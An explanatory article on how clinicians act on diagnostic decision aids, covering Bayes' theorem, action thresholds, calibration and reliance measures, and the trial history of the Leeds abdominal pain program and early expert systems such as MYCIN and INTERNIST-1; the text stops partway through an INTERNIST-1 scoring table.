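# What diagnostic decision aids show about how people act on machine probabilities

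## What does a diagnostic probability tell a clinician to do?

A diagnostic decision aid is a tool that takes a patient's data and gives a clinician a diagnosis, a ranked list of diagnoses or a probability. The clinician then decides what to do. Researchers have built these aids since the 1960s, and current ones range from scoring rules that fit on a card to language models. Medicine is a good place to study how people act on machine probabilities because researchers can often find out later who was right. They score the earlier diagnosis against a reference standard, which is the finding from an operation, a biopsy or a panel of experts.

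The idea that a machine could compute a diagnosis goes back to *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis* (Ledley and Lusted, 1959). Its subtitle names three methods: symbolic logic, which rules out the diseases that the findings contradict; probability, which weighs the remaining diseases by Bayes' theorem; and value theory, which helps to choose a treatment while the diagnosis is still uncertain. A later commentary, *Reasoning Foundations of Medical Diagnosis Revisited*, ranks the article as the most important of its kind before 1960. *A Learning Health Care System Using Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Cahan and Cimino, 2017) describes Ledley and Lusted's "learning device" as a set of notched cards, one per patient, which physicians would maintain themselves so that past links between symptoms and diseases could inform the next case.

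In this scheme, the decision to treat depends on both the probability of disease and the value placed on each possible outcome, so the probability alone can't settle it. A 20% chance of a blood clot in the lung is ample reason to start treatment, but a 20% chance of a disease whose only remedy is a dangerous operation probably isn't.

### From base rate to probability

Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a disease after a finding, based on the probability before the finding and the finding's strength. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a primer that grew out of a 1986 article by Sox, uses the example of a patient with chest pain who may have coronary artery disease (narrowed arteries of the heart). The clinician orders an exercise electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical activity during exertion.

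Suppose that 30% of patients like this one have the disease. That is the base rate: the share of patients in a given setting who have the condition, before anyone knows anything about the individual. The test comes out positive in 70% of patients with the disease and in 15% of patients without it. Now take 1,000 such patients:

- 300 have the disease, and 210 of them test positive.
- 700 do not have it, and 105 of them test positive anyway.
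- So 315 patients test positive, and 210 of the 315, or 67%, have the disease.

The same sum is quicker in odds. The likelihood ratio says how many times more probable a finding is in patients with the condition than in patients without it, here 0.70/0.15 = 4.67. Bayes' theorem then takes this form:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The odds before the test are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43 to 1. Multiplied by 4.67 they become 2 to 1, which is again 67%.

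Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so a given finding shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the starting probability. The log-odds of a probability $p$ is $\ln(p/(1-p))$. The patient's log-odds start at −0.85, and the positive test adds 1.54, for a total of 0.69, the logarithm of 2. A negative test has a likelihood ratio of 0.30/0.85 = 0.35 and adds −1.04, which lowers the patient's probability to 13%.

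The probability of disease after a test still depends heavily on the probability before it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) repeats a standard example from breast cancer screening. The base rate is 1%, and mammography detects 80% of cancers with a false-positive rate of 10%. The likelihood ratio is 8, so a positive mammogram is stronger evidence than a positive exercise test. Yet of 1,000 women screened, 8 with cancer and 99 without it test positive, so a woman with a positive result has only about a 7% chance of cancer, which surprises many physicians.

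Two weaknesses of the method recur with machine aids. First, log-odds add up only when the findings are independent of each other, both among patients with the disease and among those without it. If a second test merely repeats the information in the first, a clinician who adds another 1.54 for it will arrive at 90%, when the right answer is still 67%. According to the primer, people seldom test the independence assumption in practice.

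Somebody also has to estimate the likelihood ratio, and estimates differ. The primer lists 13 studies of computed tomography for detecting the spread of lung cancer to the lymph nodes in the middle of the chest. One study implies a likelihood ratio of 37 for an abnormal scan, and another implies 1.7. At a base rate of 50%, an abnormal scan would mean a 97% chance of spread according to the first study and 63% according to the second.

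### The action threshold

To get from a probability to a decision, the clinician needs to know how bad each kind of error would be. Let $B$ be the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, which is also the loss from failing to treat. Let $H$ be the harm of treating a patient who does not have it. With probability $p$ of disease, treating gains $pB$ on average and costs $(1-p)H$. The two are equal when

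$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{H}{B}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p = \frac{H}{H+B}.$$

The action threshold is the probability of disease above which treating is better than waiting. In 1975, Pauker and Kassirer published a formula that calculates it from how bad it is to treat a patient who doesn't have the disease and how bad it is to leave untreated one who does. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. According to the primer, many physicians would start blood thinners on a 5 to 10% chance of a clot in the lung if the patient could not have the definitive test. Under the formula, a threshold that low implies that those physicians consider a missed clot 9 to 19 times as bad as needless treatment.

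Testing complicates the choice because tests cost money and carry risks. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) therefore derived two probability thresholds. The clinician should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, should treat without testing above the upper one, and should test only between the two.

A new probability should therefore change a decision only if it falls on the other side of the threshold from the old one. The primer's example is a man with typical angina, chest pain that exertion reliably brings on. Based on his history alone, his probability of coronary disease is 90%. A positive exercise test raises it to 98% and a negative one lowers it to 76%. Most physicians would begin medical treatment at well below 76%, so he gets the same treatment either way. For the patient who started at 30%, the test can change the decision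 if the threshold is 50%, because a positive result raises his probability to 67%. But if the treatment is so safe and useful that the threshold is 10%, he is still above it after a negative result, at 13%, so the test doesn't change the decision.

This makes trials of decision aids harder to interpret than they seem. Counting changed decisions doesn't distinguish clinicians who ignored the machine's probability from those who took full account of it and found that it crossed no threshold.

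Clinicians do not seem to follow the threshold model closely. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write in *The threshold model revisited* that the model has not been widely used because its thresholds look implausibly far from those that doctors act on. They attribute this partly to people's departures from expected-utility reasoning and partly to misuse of the formula. The classic version assumes that the probability of disease and the severity of its consequences are separate quantities. When the "disease" is itself the event that treatment should prevent, such as a second clot, the formula counts the event twice. For those cases they derive another threshold, the harm of treatment divided by the fraction of events it prevents. If treatment seriously harmed 2% of patients and prevented 80% of clots, and patients minded the two outcomes equally, treatment would be worth giving when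 the risk of a clot was above 2.5%. Patients who fear the harm more than the clot would need a higher threshold, so the right threshold can differ between two people with identical test results.

### Ranking patients and stating probabilities

All of this assumes that the machine's probabilities are accurate. Researchers assess this by measuring discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well a tool ranks patients with the condition above those without it. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of patients with the condition that the tool catches against the share of patients without it that the tool wrongly flags, as the cutoff changes. The AUC equals the chance that a random patient with the condition scores higher than a random patient without it, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. Calibration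 is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a tool is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% probability have the condition.

A tool can do well on the first and badly on the second. Here is an invented one, tried on 1,000 patients:

| Stated probability | Patients | Patients with the condition | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 45 | 45% |
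| 40% | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| 10% | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| 2% | 500 | 5 | 1% |

The AUC is a respectable 0.86, but every stated probability is twice as high as it should be. Halving them all would correct the calibration without changing the AUC, because the patients would stay in the same order.

Whether the inflation does harm depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 30%, a clinician who believes the tool will treat the 200 patients in the second row. Their real risk is 20%, so treatment does them more harm than good. At 15%, the same clinician makes no wrong decisions, because the stated and true risks fall on the same side of the threshold in every row. So neither a good AUC nor poor calibration is enough to show whether a tool is safe to act on.

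A tool often becomes miscalibrated when it is used in a new setting. If a program that assumes a base rate of 30% is used in a clinic where the rate is 10%, it will report a 67% probability of disease after a positive exercise test, when the correct figure is 34%. It will still rank patients in the right order, provided the test works equally well in both places. Von Felten and colleagues give the example of a screening tool trained on data from a dengue outbreak. After the outbreak, it may overdiagnose dengue and miss influenza and the common cold.

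### Five kinds of aid

The aids differ in what they show the user, and only some give a number that a clinician could compare with a threshold.

Bayesian programs, which came first, store how often each finding occurs in each disease, apply Bayes' theorem to the patient's findings and print a probability for every disease on a short list. The Leeds program for acute abdominal pain was the first large bedside test of this approach. According to Adams, in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, a chapter on the reasoning of the expert system MYCIN, the main obstacle for such programs was the lack of data from which to estimate all the probabilities.

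**Expert systems** got around that shortage by encoding specialists' knowledge as rules or disease profiles. INTERNIST-1 covered 570 diseases, and DXplain more than 2,400 diseases and 5,000 findings. A complete table of how often each of DXplain's findings occurs in each disease would need 12 million entries. Systems for general medicine typically give the user a ranked list of diseases rather than probabilities. Cahan and Cimino complained in 2017 that such systems still held no base rates, with the partial exception of a discontinued one called Iliad. Without base rates, a system can rank a rare disease above a more likely common one because the patient's findings match the rare disease more closely.

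**Risk scores** are much narrower. The primer describes one for patients about to have surgery. The clinician adds up points for the findings that best predict a heart complication, then looks up how often complications occurred in earlier patients with similar totals. The hospital's electronic record calculates newer scores automatically. The user sees either a number or a category such as "high risk", which shows neither the number nor the threshold someone chose for that category.

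Image classifiers learn from large sets of labelled scans, slides or photographs. They usually mark the image, for example with a box around a suspicious patch, and sometimes add a score. The mark shows the clinician where to look. Without a calibrated score, the clinician cannot tell how worried to be about what is marked, and cannot tell whether the software found nothing in an unmarked image or found something that scored just below its cutoff.

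Language models can take a case as a doctor would write it up, and they answer in prose, giving candidate diagnoses with reasons but often no number unless the user asks for one. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on infectious disease consultations, cautions that users easily overlook confabulations, which are statements the model has made up.

### What counts as relying too much or too little

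Under-reliance means giving a machine's output less weight than its accuracy warrants, and over-reliance means giving it more. Many experiments use a cruder definition that judges each case separately. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review by Raees and Papangelis (2026), defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. These cases are easy to count, but the count can include bad luck as over-reliance. A clinician who treats patients when a well-calibrated aid gives a 67% probability of disease will treat a healthy patient about one time in three, without giving the aid too much weight in any of those cases.

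Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point to a contradiction that arises when reliance is counted case by case. When a person with a machine does worse than the machine alone, the person seems to have relied on it too little. Yet in several experiments most of the lost performance came from accepting wrong recommendations, which is over-reliance by that count. Guo and colleagues propose comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and dividing the shortfall into two parts. One part comes from following the machine too often or too rarely overall, and the other from following it about as often as one should but in the wrong cases.

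Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" and distinguishes two errors. In an omission error, the user misses a problem because the machine missed it, and in a commission error, the user follows a wrong instruction. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the human oversight clause in the EU's AI Act, defines automation bias as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. This definition covers both relying on a machine without checking and relying on it too much, but either can happen without the other. A doctor may check everything and still overrate the machine, or may check nothing and rarely go wrong because the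 machine is so accurate.

We can't infer any of these from how often clinicians agree with the machine. Imagine two doctors who each see 100 patients and each end up with the machine's diagnosis in 90. The first doctor reached those 90 diagnoses before seeing the machine's answer, and kept a different diagnosis in the other 10. The second initially agreed with the machine in only 60 cases, then switched to its answer in 30 of the other 40. Guo and colleagues define reliance only over the cases where person and machine differ at first, so by their measure the first doctor followed the machine 0% of the time and the second 75%. Von Felten and colleagues likewise exclude every case in which the first judgment already matches the advice, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the machine or thought the same independently.

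Whether a 75% switching rate is too high or too low depends on how often the machine was right. A doctor who couldn't tell which of those 40 disputed cases the machine got right should have switched every time if it was right in 36, and never if it was right in 4.

To measure how a machine's advice affects a decision, researchers need to know what the person would have concluded without it. They usually record one judgment before the advice and another after it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two measures that use this design, the fraction of people who switch and the "weight of advice", which is how far they move towards the machine's answer. A doctor who starts at 30%, sees 70% and settles on 40% has moved a quarter of the way. But writing down a first opinion may make people more inclined to defend it, and in many clinics the machine's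 output is on the screen before the doctor has formed an opinion. A control group without the aid avoids both problems, and the experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* used one to work out which prescribing errors the software had caused. However, a control group shows effects on the group and doesn't show which individual decisions the machine changed.

Most of the careful measurement of appropriate reliance so far has involved people who are not doctors. Raees and Papangelis found 22 experiments, across all fields, that measured it by behaviour and not only by questionnaire, and the participants in 20 of them were novices.

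## What happened when surgeons were given the Leeds abdominal pain program?

The longest record of doctors using a diagnostic program comes from patients with acute abdominal pain, which in this research means pain that began within the past week. Tim de Dombal, a Leeds surgeon, and his colleagues wrote a Bayesian program for these patients around 1970, and hospitals in Britain and abroad tested it for the next twenty years.

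About half of patients with acute abdominal pain have what surgeons call non-specific abdominal pain, meaning that no serious cause is found and the pain goes away. Around a quarter have appendicitis. *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain* (Liu, Wyatt and colleagues, 2006) reports that up to 25% of operations find nothing that needed surgery, but that delay can leave 20% of patients with a perforated appendix, which raises the risk of death from 0.3% to 1.7%. Acute abdominal pain suits a study of machine advice because seven diagnoses cover nearly all patients and an operation often shows which diagnosis was correct.

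### How the program reached a probability

The doctor first took a history, examined the patient and filled in a form with 36 items, such as where the pain started, how long it had lasted, and whether the abdomen was rigid. According to Hasman's 1999 commentary on the Leeds work, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, the team chose the items by checking whether different doctors recorded the same finding in the same way. They dropped the items on which doctors disagreed and wrote exact definitions for the rest.

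A research assistant then typed the answers into the computer. It held the frequency of each finding in each disease, counted from the records of past patients (600 of them at first, and 6,000 from 13 countries by the 1980s). For each disease $D_i$ on the list, the program multiplied the base rate by the frequency of every finding $f_j$ in that disease, then divided by the total for all the diseases:

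$$P(D_i \mid f_1,\dots,f_n) = \frac{P(D_i)\prod_j P(f_j \mid D_i)}{\sum_k P(D_k)\prod_j P(f_j \mid D_k)}$$

Here is the calculation for a patient with two findings and three possible diseases. The base rates come from the first Leeds trial, and the other percentages are invented. Rebound tenderness is pain when the examiner suddenly lifts their hand off the abdomen.

| Disease | Base rate | Pain low on the right | Rebound tenderness | Product | Probability |
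|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 28% | 75% | 70% | 0.1470 | 82.8% |
| Non-specific pain | 49% | 30% | 20% | 0.0294 | 16.6% |
| Inflamed gallbladder | 8.6% | 5% | 25% | 0.0011 | 0.6% |

The multiplication assumes that findings are independent, but abdominal findings often aren't. A patient with rebound tenderness will often tense the abdominal muscles as well. If the two signs always occurred together and had the same frequencies, entering the second would raise the probability of appendicitis from 83% to 94% without adding any information. Liu and colleagues note that this double counting makes the method's predictions overoptimistic. The most probable disease will usually still rank first, so double counting mainly harms calibration.

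The probabilities also have to add up to 100%, even when the patient's disease isn't on the program's list. A patient with a bleeding ovarian cyst gets a printout that divides the 100% among appendicitis, gallbladder disease and the other listed diseases.

De Dombal's team denied that this was "computer diagnosis" and compared the program to a stethoscope. Often a stethoscope only confirms what the doctor already thought. Sometimes the sounds are hard to interpret or clash with the doctor's impression, and the doctor is free to disregard them. In a few cases they change that impression enough to make the doctor look for more evidence, which leads to the right diagnosis. This is an attractive model for using a machine's probability, but it includes no rule for when to disregard the output, and a doctor who does so whenever it clashes with a first impression will gain nothing from the program.

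### The first trials in Leeds

The first trial, published in 1972, covered 304 emergency patients at Leeds General Infirmary in 1971. The team entered into the program what the registrar, a surgeon in training, recorded on first seeing each patient. They counted the disease with the highest probability as the computer's diagnosis. They withheld the output from the surgeons so that it wouldn't influence treatment.

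The program was right in 279 cases (91.8%), and the most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 242 (79.6%). The registrars, whose notes the program used, were right in 77.0%. Most of the program's advantage came from distinguishing appendicitis from non-specific pain. It identified 84 of the 85 patients with appendicitis and wrongly diagnosed it in 6 with non-specific pain. The senior doctors identified 75 and wrongly diagnosed it in 27. Six patients whose appendicitis the surgeons had first diagnosed as non-specific pain waited more than eight hours for their operation.

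The comparison put the program at a disadvantage in some ways. Senior doctors often arrived hours later, when the signs were clearer. The team also counted as failures eight patients whose condition was not on the program's list and two for whom the doctors could not agree on what to enter. But the program had the advantage of being tested in the hospital where its developers had built it. The surgeons never saw its output in time to use it, so the trial measured the program's accuracy, not what surgeons would do with the output.

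In a companion study of 472 patients, the Leeds team tested whether experienced doctors' estimates of how often each finding occurs in each disease could replace the patient records, as several researchers at the time hoped. According to Hasman, the program did significantly worse with the doctors' estimates than with frequencies from real cases. Liu and colleagues tabulate two versions of the program from this study. One identified 120 of 121 patients with appendicitis, and the other, presumably the one that used estimates, identified 111. The unaided doctors identified 106 of 122.

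If that reading is right, the doctors misjudged how often the findings occur and also combined them poorly. The program improved when real frequencies replaced the doctors' estimates, but even with those estimates it did somewhat better than the doctors did.

In 1974 de Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks reported on 552 patients. Overall accuracy had barely changed, at 91.5% for the computer and 81.2% for the senior clinician, but the surgeons had improved markedly during the trial. The share of appendices that perforated before the operation fell from 36% to 4%, and operations that found nothing wrong became much rarer. After the trial closed in August 1972, both rates went back towards their old levels.

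De Dombal and colleagues suggested that the surgeons had benefited from constant feedback and from the discipline of putting their findings into a form the computer could use. The relapse suggests the habit didn't last once the trial no longer required it. But British house surgeons, the most junior doctors on the ward, changed posts every six months, so many of those working after August 1972 may never have taken part. The sample was also small, with only 85 cases of appendicitis in eleven months. The surgeons fell back towards their original level, whereas some researchers fear that modern AI will cause doctors to lose skills they already had.

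### Eight hospitals and 16,737 patients

By the 1980s the program ran on desktop machines such as the Apple IIe, which made a much larger test possible. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) compared 4,075 patients seen before the program was available with 12,662 seen afterwards. More than 250 doctors in eight hospitals took part, and this time they could see the program's output while deciding.

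| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Surgical team's diagnosis correct after tests | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| First doctor missed a condition needing emergency surgery | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| Appendix perforated before removal | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Patients who died | 1.20% | 0.92% |

The fall in deaths could easily be chance (p = 0.34). The other changes are too large for that.

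The rise of almost 20 points in the first doctor's accuracy is less impressive than it looks. Part of it came from doctors writing down a diagnosis more often, because Adams and colleagues counted a missing diagnosis as an error and the share of patients for whom the first doctor wrote nothing fell from 14% to 2%. At the three hospitals with a computer in the emergency department, 5,825 of the 9,150 patients in the second period (64%) had non-specific pain. A doctor who wrote "non-specific" on every form there would have scored 64% and missed every case of appendicitis. Before the program arrived, the average first doctor in the study scored well below that. Some of what the doctors learned may have been the base rate, that most people who come in with abdominal pain have nothing seriously wrong.

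The outcomes are better evidence. Operations in which surgeons found nothing needing surgery fell from 313 a year to 174, and perforations fell too. If surgeons had only raised their threshold for operating, they would have done fewer needless operations but seen more perforations. Since both fell, they must have become better at telling which patients needed surgery, or at least quicker to act on those who did.

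Four of the hospitals also tried to separate the effects of the package's parts by dividing 112 doctors into groups with different kinds of support. One kind was feedback, which here means reports to the doctors on their own performance.

| Support | First doctor's diagnosis correct |
|---|---|
| None (earlier period) | 45.7% |
| Structured form | 56.7% |
| Form and computer | 64.8% |
| Form, computer and feedback | 68% or more |

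Accuracy rose by 11 points with the forms, by another 8 with the computer and by at least 3 more with feedback. Using a regression analysis, Adams and colleagues estimated that the forms and the computer contributed about equally.

The program's top diagnosis was right in 3,911 of 5,739 cases, or 68.2%. That is far below the 91.8% of the first trial, and about the same as the doctors achieved with all three kinds of support. The 68.2% leaves out patients whose diagnoses doctors considered too obvious to enter, and including them raises it to just over 70%.

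The results don't include what each doctor thought before seeing the program's output, so they can't show whether doctors reached the program's level of accuracy simply by following it. Where the trial called for immediate use of the computer, doctors ran the program themselves in only 44.5% of cases, and a research assistant ran it for them in about another 30%. The few doctors who were hostile to the program ignored it.

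### What a before-and-after comparison leaves open

The comparison counts any other change in a hospital between the two periods as an effect of the program. New staff may have arrived, or a keen consultant leading the project may have started teaching more. Doctors may also work more carefully because they know researchers are watching (the Hawthorne effect). Adams and colleagues knew of these problems. They showed that the mix of patients was similar in both periods and argued that staggering the introduction of support in four hospitals corrected for the Hawthorne effect.

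That argument is stronger for the computer than for the form. Doctors with the form alone and doctors with both the form and the computer knew they were in a study, so being watched should not explain the 8-point difference between them. The 11 points credited to the form come from comparing the study period with the time before it, so they include any effect of being watched and of anything else that had changed, which makes the form's contribution less certain than the computer's.

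The researchers' scoring could also have inflated the improvement. They compared the first diagnosis with the one at discharge and followed patients no further. A patient sent home from the emergency department with "non-specific pain" has had no operation or overnight observation that might contradict the diagnosis. In the three hospitals with a computer in the emergency department, doctors admitted 55.8% of patients before the program was introduced and 47.4% afterwards. More of the later diagnoses may therefore have counted as correct because nobody checked them. This can't explain the drop in perforations, since the surgeon sees a perforated appendix during the operation.

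### Sutton's attack and the London figures

The harshest critic was Graham Sutton, who had worked with the program in Scotland. In *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, Sutton (1989) criticized the earlier studies for poor design, bias, selective reporting and naive statistics. He accepted that patients had done better after the program was introduced, but attributed much of the improvement to structured data collection and some to feedback. He wanted future work to focus on those two and drop the computer.

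Later that year, Sutton's *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (1989) reported a test on 6,962 cases in three Scottish hospitals. The original program was right in 48 to 59% of cases, depending on the hospital, and an amended version in 56 to 62%. The clinicians were right in 65% of cases at all three. Sutton concluded that programs based on Bayes' theorem had no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain.

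The Scottish test had its own faults. The original program could not return a gynaecological or urological diagnosis, the analysis excluded patients who never got a definite diagnosis, and the doctors made little use of the forms or the computer. The program also compared better with the doctors on appendicitis alone, for which Liu and colleagues extracted figures from about 5,000 of Sutton's cases. The program identified 81.2% of the patients with appendicitis, and the doctors identified 80.8%. The program correctly ruled out appendicitis in 87.5% of the patients without it, and the doctors did so in 90.5%. The two were nearly level on the decision that matters most to a surgeon, so most of the program's deficit must have come from confusing the other conditions.

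His conclusion doesn't follow from the accuracy figures. A program that is less accurate than its user can still help if it is right in some cases where the user is wrong and the user can tell which cases those are. Testing whether surgeons could do that required comparing surgeons who had the program with surgeons who didn't.

In 1992, Wellwood, Johannessen and Spiegelhalter published a comparison of doctors working with and without the aids, covering 5,193 patients. Liu and colleagues classify it as a randomised trial with four groups of doctors. One group had no aid, one had the form, one had the form and the program's printout, and one had both, plus monthly feedback meetings. The trial was the only study of the effects on care that met Liu and colleagues' standards.

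Unaided doctors admitted 42.8% of their patients, while the aided groups admitted 34.2% to 38.5%. Unaided doctors recognised 28.4% of appendicitis cases, compared with 42.4% to 47.9% in the aided groups, but this difference was not statistically significant. The groups showed no detectable difference in perforations or needless operations, the two outcomes that had improved so much in the 1986 study. Wellwood and colleagues traced nearly all the benefit to better recognition of non-specific pain, which fits the idea that doctors had mainly learned whom they could safely send home.

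The randomisation is less secure than the classification suggests. Wellwood worked at Whipps Cross Hospital in London, one of the eight hospitals in the 1986 study, and Adams and colleagues list 5,194 patients there. Before the program arrived, Whipps Cross admitted 42.8% of patients, exactly the figure for the supposed control group. The two groups are almost certainly the same patients. If so, the unaided group comes from the period before the program, and only comparisons among the three aided groups avoid the before-and-after problem.

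Liu and colleagues found just one other study that compared the accuracy of aided and unaided doctors. It tested a different diagnostic score on about 1,400 patients in the 1990s. Aided doctors were not detectably better at recognising appendicitis, and the share of patients without appendicitis in whom they correctly ruled it out fell from 86.4% to 78.1%.

### How the program lost accuracy when it moved

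The program's accuracy first dropped in the hospital where it began, the General Infirmary at Leeds. Wilson, Wilson and colleagues (1977) tried it on 1,196 patients in the emergency department, where it was right in about 65% of cases. That was no better than the doctors, who were using a structured case sheet. The program's developers had built it for surgical patients, and emergency patients had a much broader mix of complaints.

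Results elsewhere varied widely. The table gives figures for appendicitis from the review by Liu and colleagues.

| Test of the Leeds program | Appendicitis cases identified | Other patients correctly ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Leeds, 1972 | 84 of 85 (99%) | 208 of 217 (96%) |
| Away from Leeds, by its developers, 1980 | 83 of 102 (81%) | 164 of 211 (78%) |
| Rural Norway, 1987 | 13 of 18 (72%) | 31 of 59 (53%) |
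| Wellwood and colleagues, 1992 | 82 of 130 (63%) | 1,757 of 1,855 (95%) |
| Independent evaluators, 1993 | 111 of 211 (53%) | 938 of 1,043 (90%) |

Other aids for abdominal pain and many later risk scores show the same pattern. Liu and colleagues compared 30 studies using the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in patients with appendicitis divided by the odds in patients without it. The ratio was about eight times as high in tests at the centre where the aid was built as in tests at other centres, and three times as high when developers evaluated their own aid as when outsiders did. These effects overlap because developers usually test an aid where they built it, and the review included too few studies to separate them.

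Hasman gives several reasons for the trouble. Family doctors refer different kinds of patients to different hospitals, so the base rates differ. Doctors in different places also use the same term to mean different things, which changes how often each finding is recorded. Hasman thinks this could make the program dangerous. In the Norwegian test, 18% of patients had a condition that was not on the program's list, compared with under 3% in Leeds.

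The difference in base rates cannot fully explain the program's errors in London. Only 6% of the London patients had appendicitis, compared with 28% in the first Leeds trial. A program that still assumed the Leeds base rate would diagnose appendicitis too often, and this one did. It gave the diagnosis 180 times when there were 130 cases, and 98 of the 180 were false alarms. But too high a base rate should also make missed cases rarer, and the program missed 48 of the 130. The findings had probably changed too. Junior doctors in an emergency department see patients earlier in the illness, before the typical signs have developed, and they may elicit those signs less reliably than a surgical registrar. Correcting the base rate would not fix that, so the hospital would have to count again how often each finding occurred with each disease, using its own patients.

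### Form, feedback or probability?

If we take the 1986 figures at face value, the computer accounts for about 8 of the 22 or more points that the full package added to the first doctor's accuracy, or roughly a third. The probability itself probably contributed no more than that, because using the computer also meant going over the findings a second time, often with a research assistant, and learning quickly what a large set of past cases suggested.

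*Can computer aided teaching packages improve clinical care* (de Dombal, Dallos and McAdam, 1991) tested whether doctors needed a computed probability for each patient. It compared three kinds of support at Whipps Cross and at Airedale General Hospital in Yorkshire, over periods that included 12,506 patients. Doctors who used the form with live computer output got better results than those who used the form alone. Doctors who used the form and studied a computer-based teaching package away from the patient did at least as well as those with live output. Much of the computer's contribution therefore seems to have been knowledge that doctors could learn beforehand and apply themselves. This study, too, compared groups of doctors over different periods, so it supports that interpretation but does not prove it.

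De Dombal, the program's inventor, had come round to a view similar to that of its harshest critic. In *Computer-aided decision support in acute abdominal pain* (1990), he drew on studies of nearly 100,000 patients and argued that the aids brought substantial benefits, "mostly due to the constant stimulus" they gave.

Some evidence suggests that the forms were not the main reason for the improvement. In hospitals that had used the program for years, perforations and needless operations rose back towards their old rates when the computer was unavailable, although doctors were still filling in the forms. A form on its own doesn't always help, either. In another before-and-after comparison, *Impact of Clinical Experience and Diagnostic Performance* (Laurell, Hansson and Gunnarsson, 2015) reports that doctors at a Swedish hospital made the right preliminary diagnosis for 58% of 790 patients in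 1996, and for 54% of 3,073 patients between 1997 and 2000, when they used a structured schedule. A form may only work when doctors expect someone to review what they wrote and give them feedback.

The program probably improved care mainly by changing how doctors gathered evidence and how soon they learned of their mistakes. The probability it gave for each patient added something, perhaps a few points of accuracy, but the studies never isolated that effect. To do so, researchers would have needed to randomly assign doctors to two groups, give both the same form, data entry and feedback, and show the program's output to only one group.

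### Why hospitals stopped using it

Users approved of the program, but it did not become part of routine work. Of the 76 doctors who answered a survey after the 1986 study, 94% of those who gave a view wanted it more widely available, though 30% said it took too long when they were busy. Hasman says the desktop version takes five minutes a patient, which adds up to 75 to 100 minutes a day for a doctor who sees 15 to 20 patients. He adds that clinicians are usually certain of their diagnosis and see no reason to consult a program.

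In 1987 seven health districts in north-west England began a trial of the program. Clyma and Lancaster (1993), in *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain*, found that only two still used it in routine care after 12 months. They interviewed the chief executives, responsible consultants and clerical staff, and identified three obstacles: consultants did not support the program, junior doctors disliked it, and the districts had too few clerks to keep it running. The hospitals in the 1986 study had project leaders, usually consultant surgeons, and several had paid assistants who entered data and followed up patients. Liu and colleagues found that emergency doctors' rates of using an aid for abdominal pain ranged from 10% to 77% across six studies. They also estimated, under assumptions that favour cheap tools, that a paper checklist would be 100 to 900 times as cost-effective as the computer.

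## Did the expert systems of the 1970s to 1990s improve their users' diagnoses?

The Leeds program covered a handful of diagnoses and took its frequencies from past patients. From the 1970s, expert systems relied largely on specialists' judgement instead, and some covered hundreds of diseases. In the main trial of two such systems, doctors and medical students listed the correct disease in about 6 more cases per 100 after consulting one. But few doctors used the systems for real patients.

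### How the programs scored a disease

A Stanford team wrote MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. The program stored its knowledge as if-then rules. To check whether a patient might have a streptococcal infection, for example, it looked up the rules with that conclusion and prompted the doctor for the findings they required.

Each rule had a certainty factor, a number for how strongly its findings supported its conclusion. If the factors had been pure statements of probability, the factor for a hypothesis $h$ after supporting findings $e$ would have approximated

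$$CF = \frac{P(h \mid e) - P(h)}{1 - P(h)},$$

which is the share of the remaining doubt that the findings remove. An exercise test that raises the probability of coronary disease from 30% to 67% removes 37 of the 70 points of doubt, so its factor is a little over 0.5. In a clinic with a base rate of 10%, the same test raises the probability to 34%, and the factor is only 0.27. A rule with one fixed factor therefore suits only one base rate.

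When two rules with factors $x$ and $y$ supported the same conclusion, MYCIN combined them as $x + y(1-x)$. Two rules of 0.1 each give 0.19, just below MYCIN's threshold of 0.2 for considering a hypothesis. With many weak rules, the total rises to 0.99 for almost any hypothesis.

MYCIN's builders came to see its certainty factors as measures of importance rather than probabilities. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, a chapter looking back on the project, they write that a factor mixed how likely an infection was with how risky it would be to leave it untreated. That makes the factors awkward to use with an action threshold, which already allows for the harm of a missed infection. A doctor who read 0.6 as 60%, and then set a low threshold because untreated meningitis is so dangerous, would count the danger twice.

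INTERNIST-1, from the University of Pittsburgh, used points. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, explain the scoring. Each disease had a profile that rated its findings in two ways. The evoking strength, from 0 to 5, was how strongly the finding suggested the disease, and the frequency, from 1 to 5, was how often patients with the disease had the finding. Each finding also had an "import", which was how much it needed explaining whatever the disease. Here is part of a calculation for alcoholic hepatitis, using ratings from the real profile except for the swollen joint, which is invented:

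| Finding | Rating | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Recent drinking | Evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| Tenderness over the liver | Evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| Bilirubin in the urine | Evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| Jaundice | Evoking strength 1 | +4 |
| No fever, though most patients have one | Frequency 4 | −15 |
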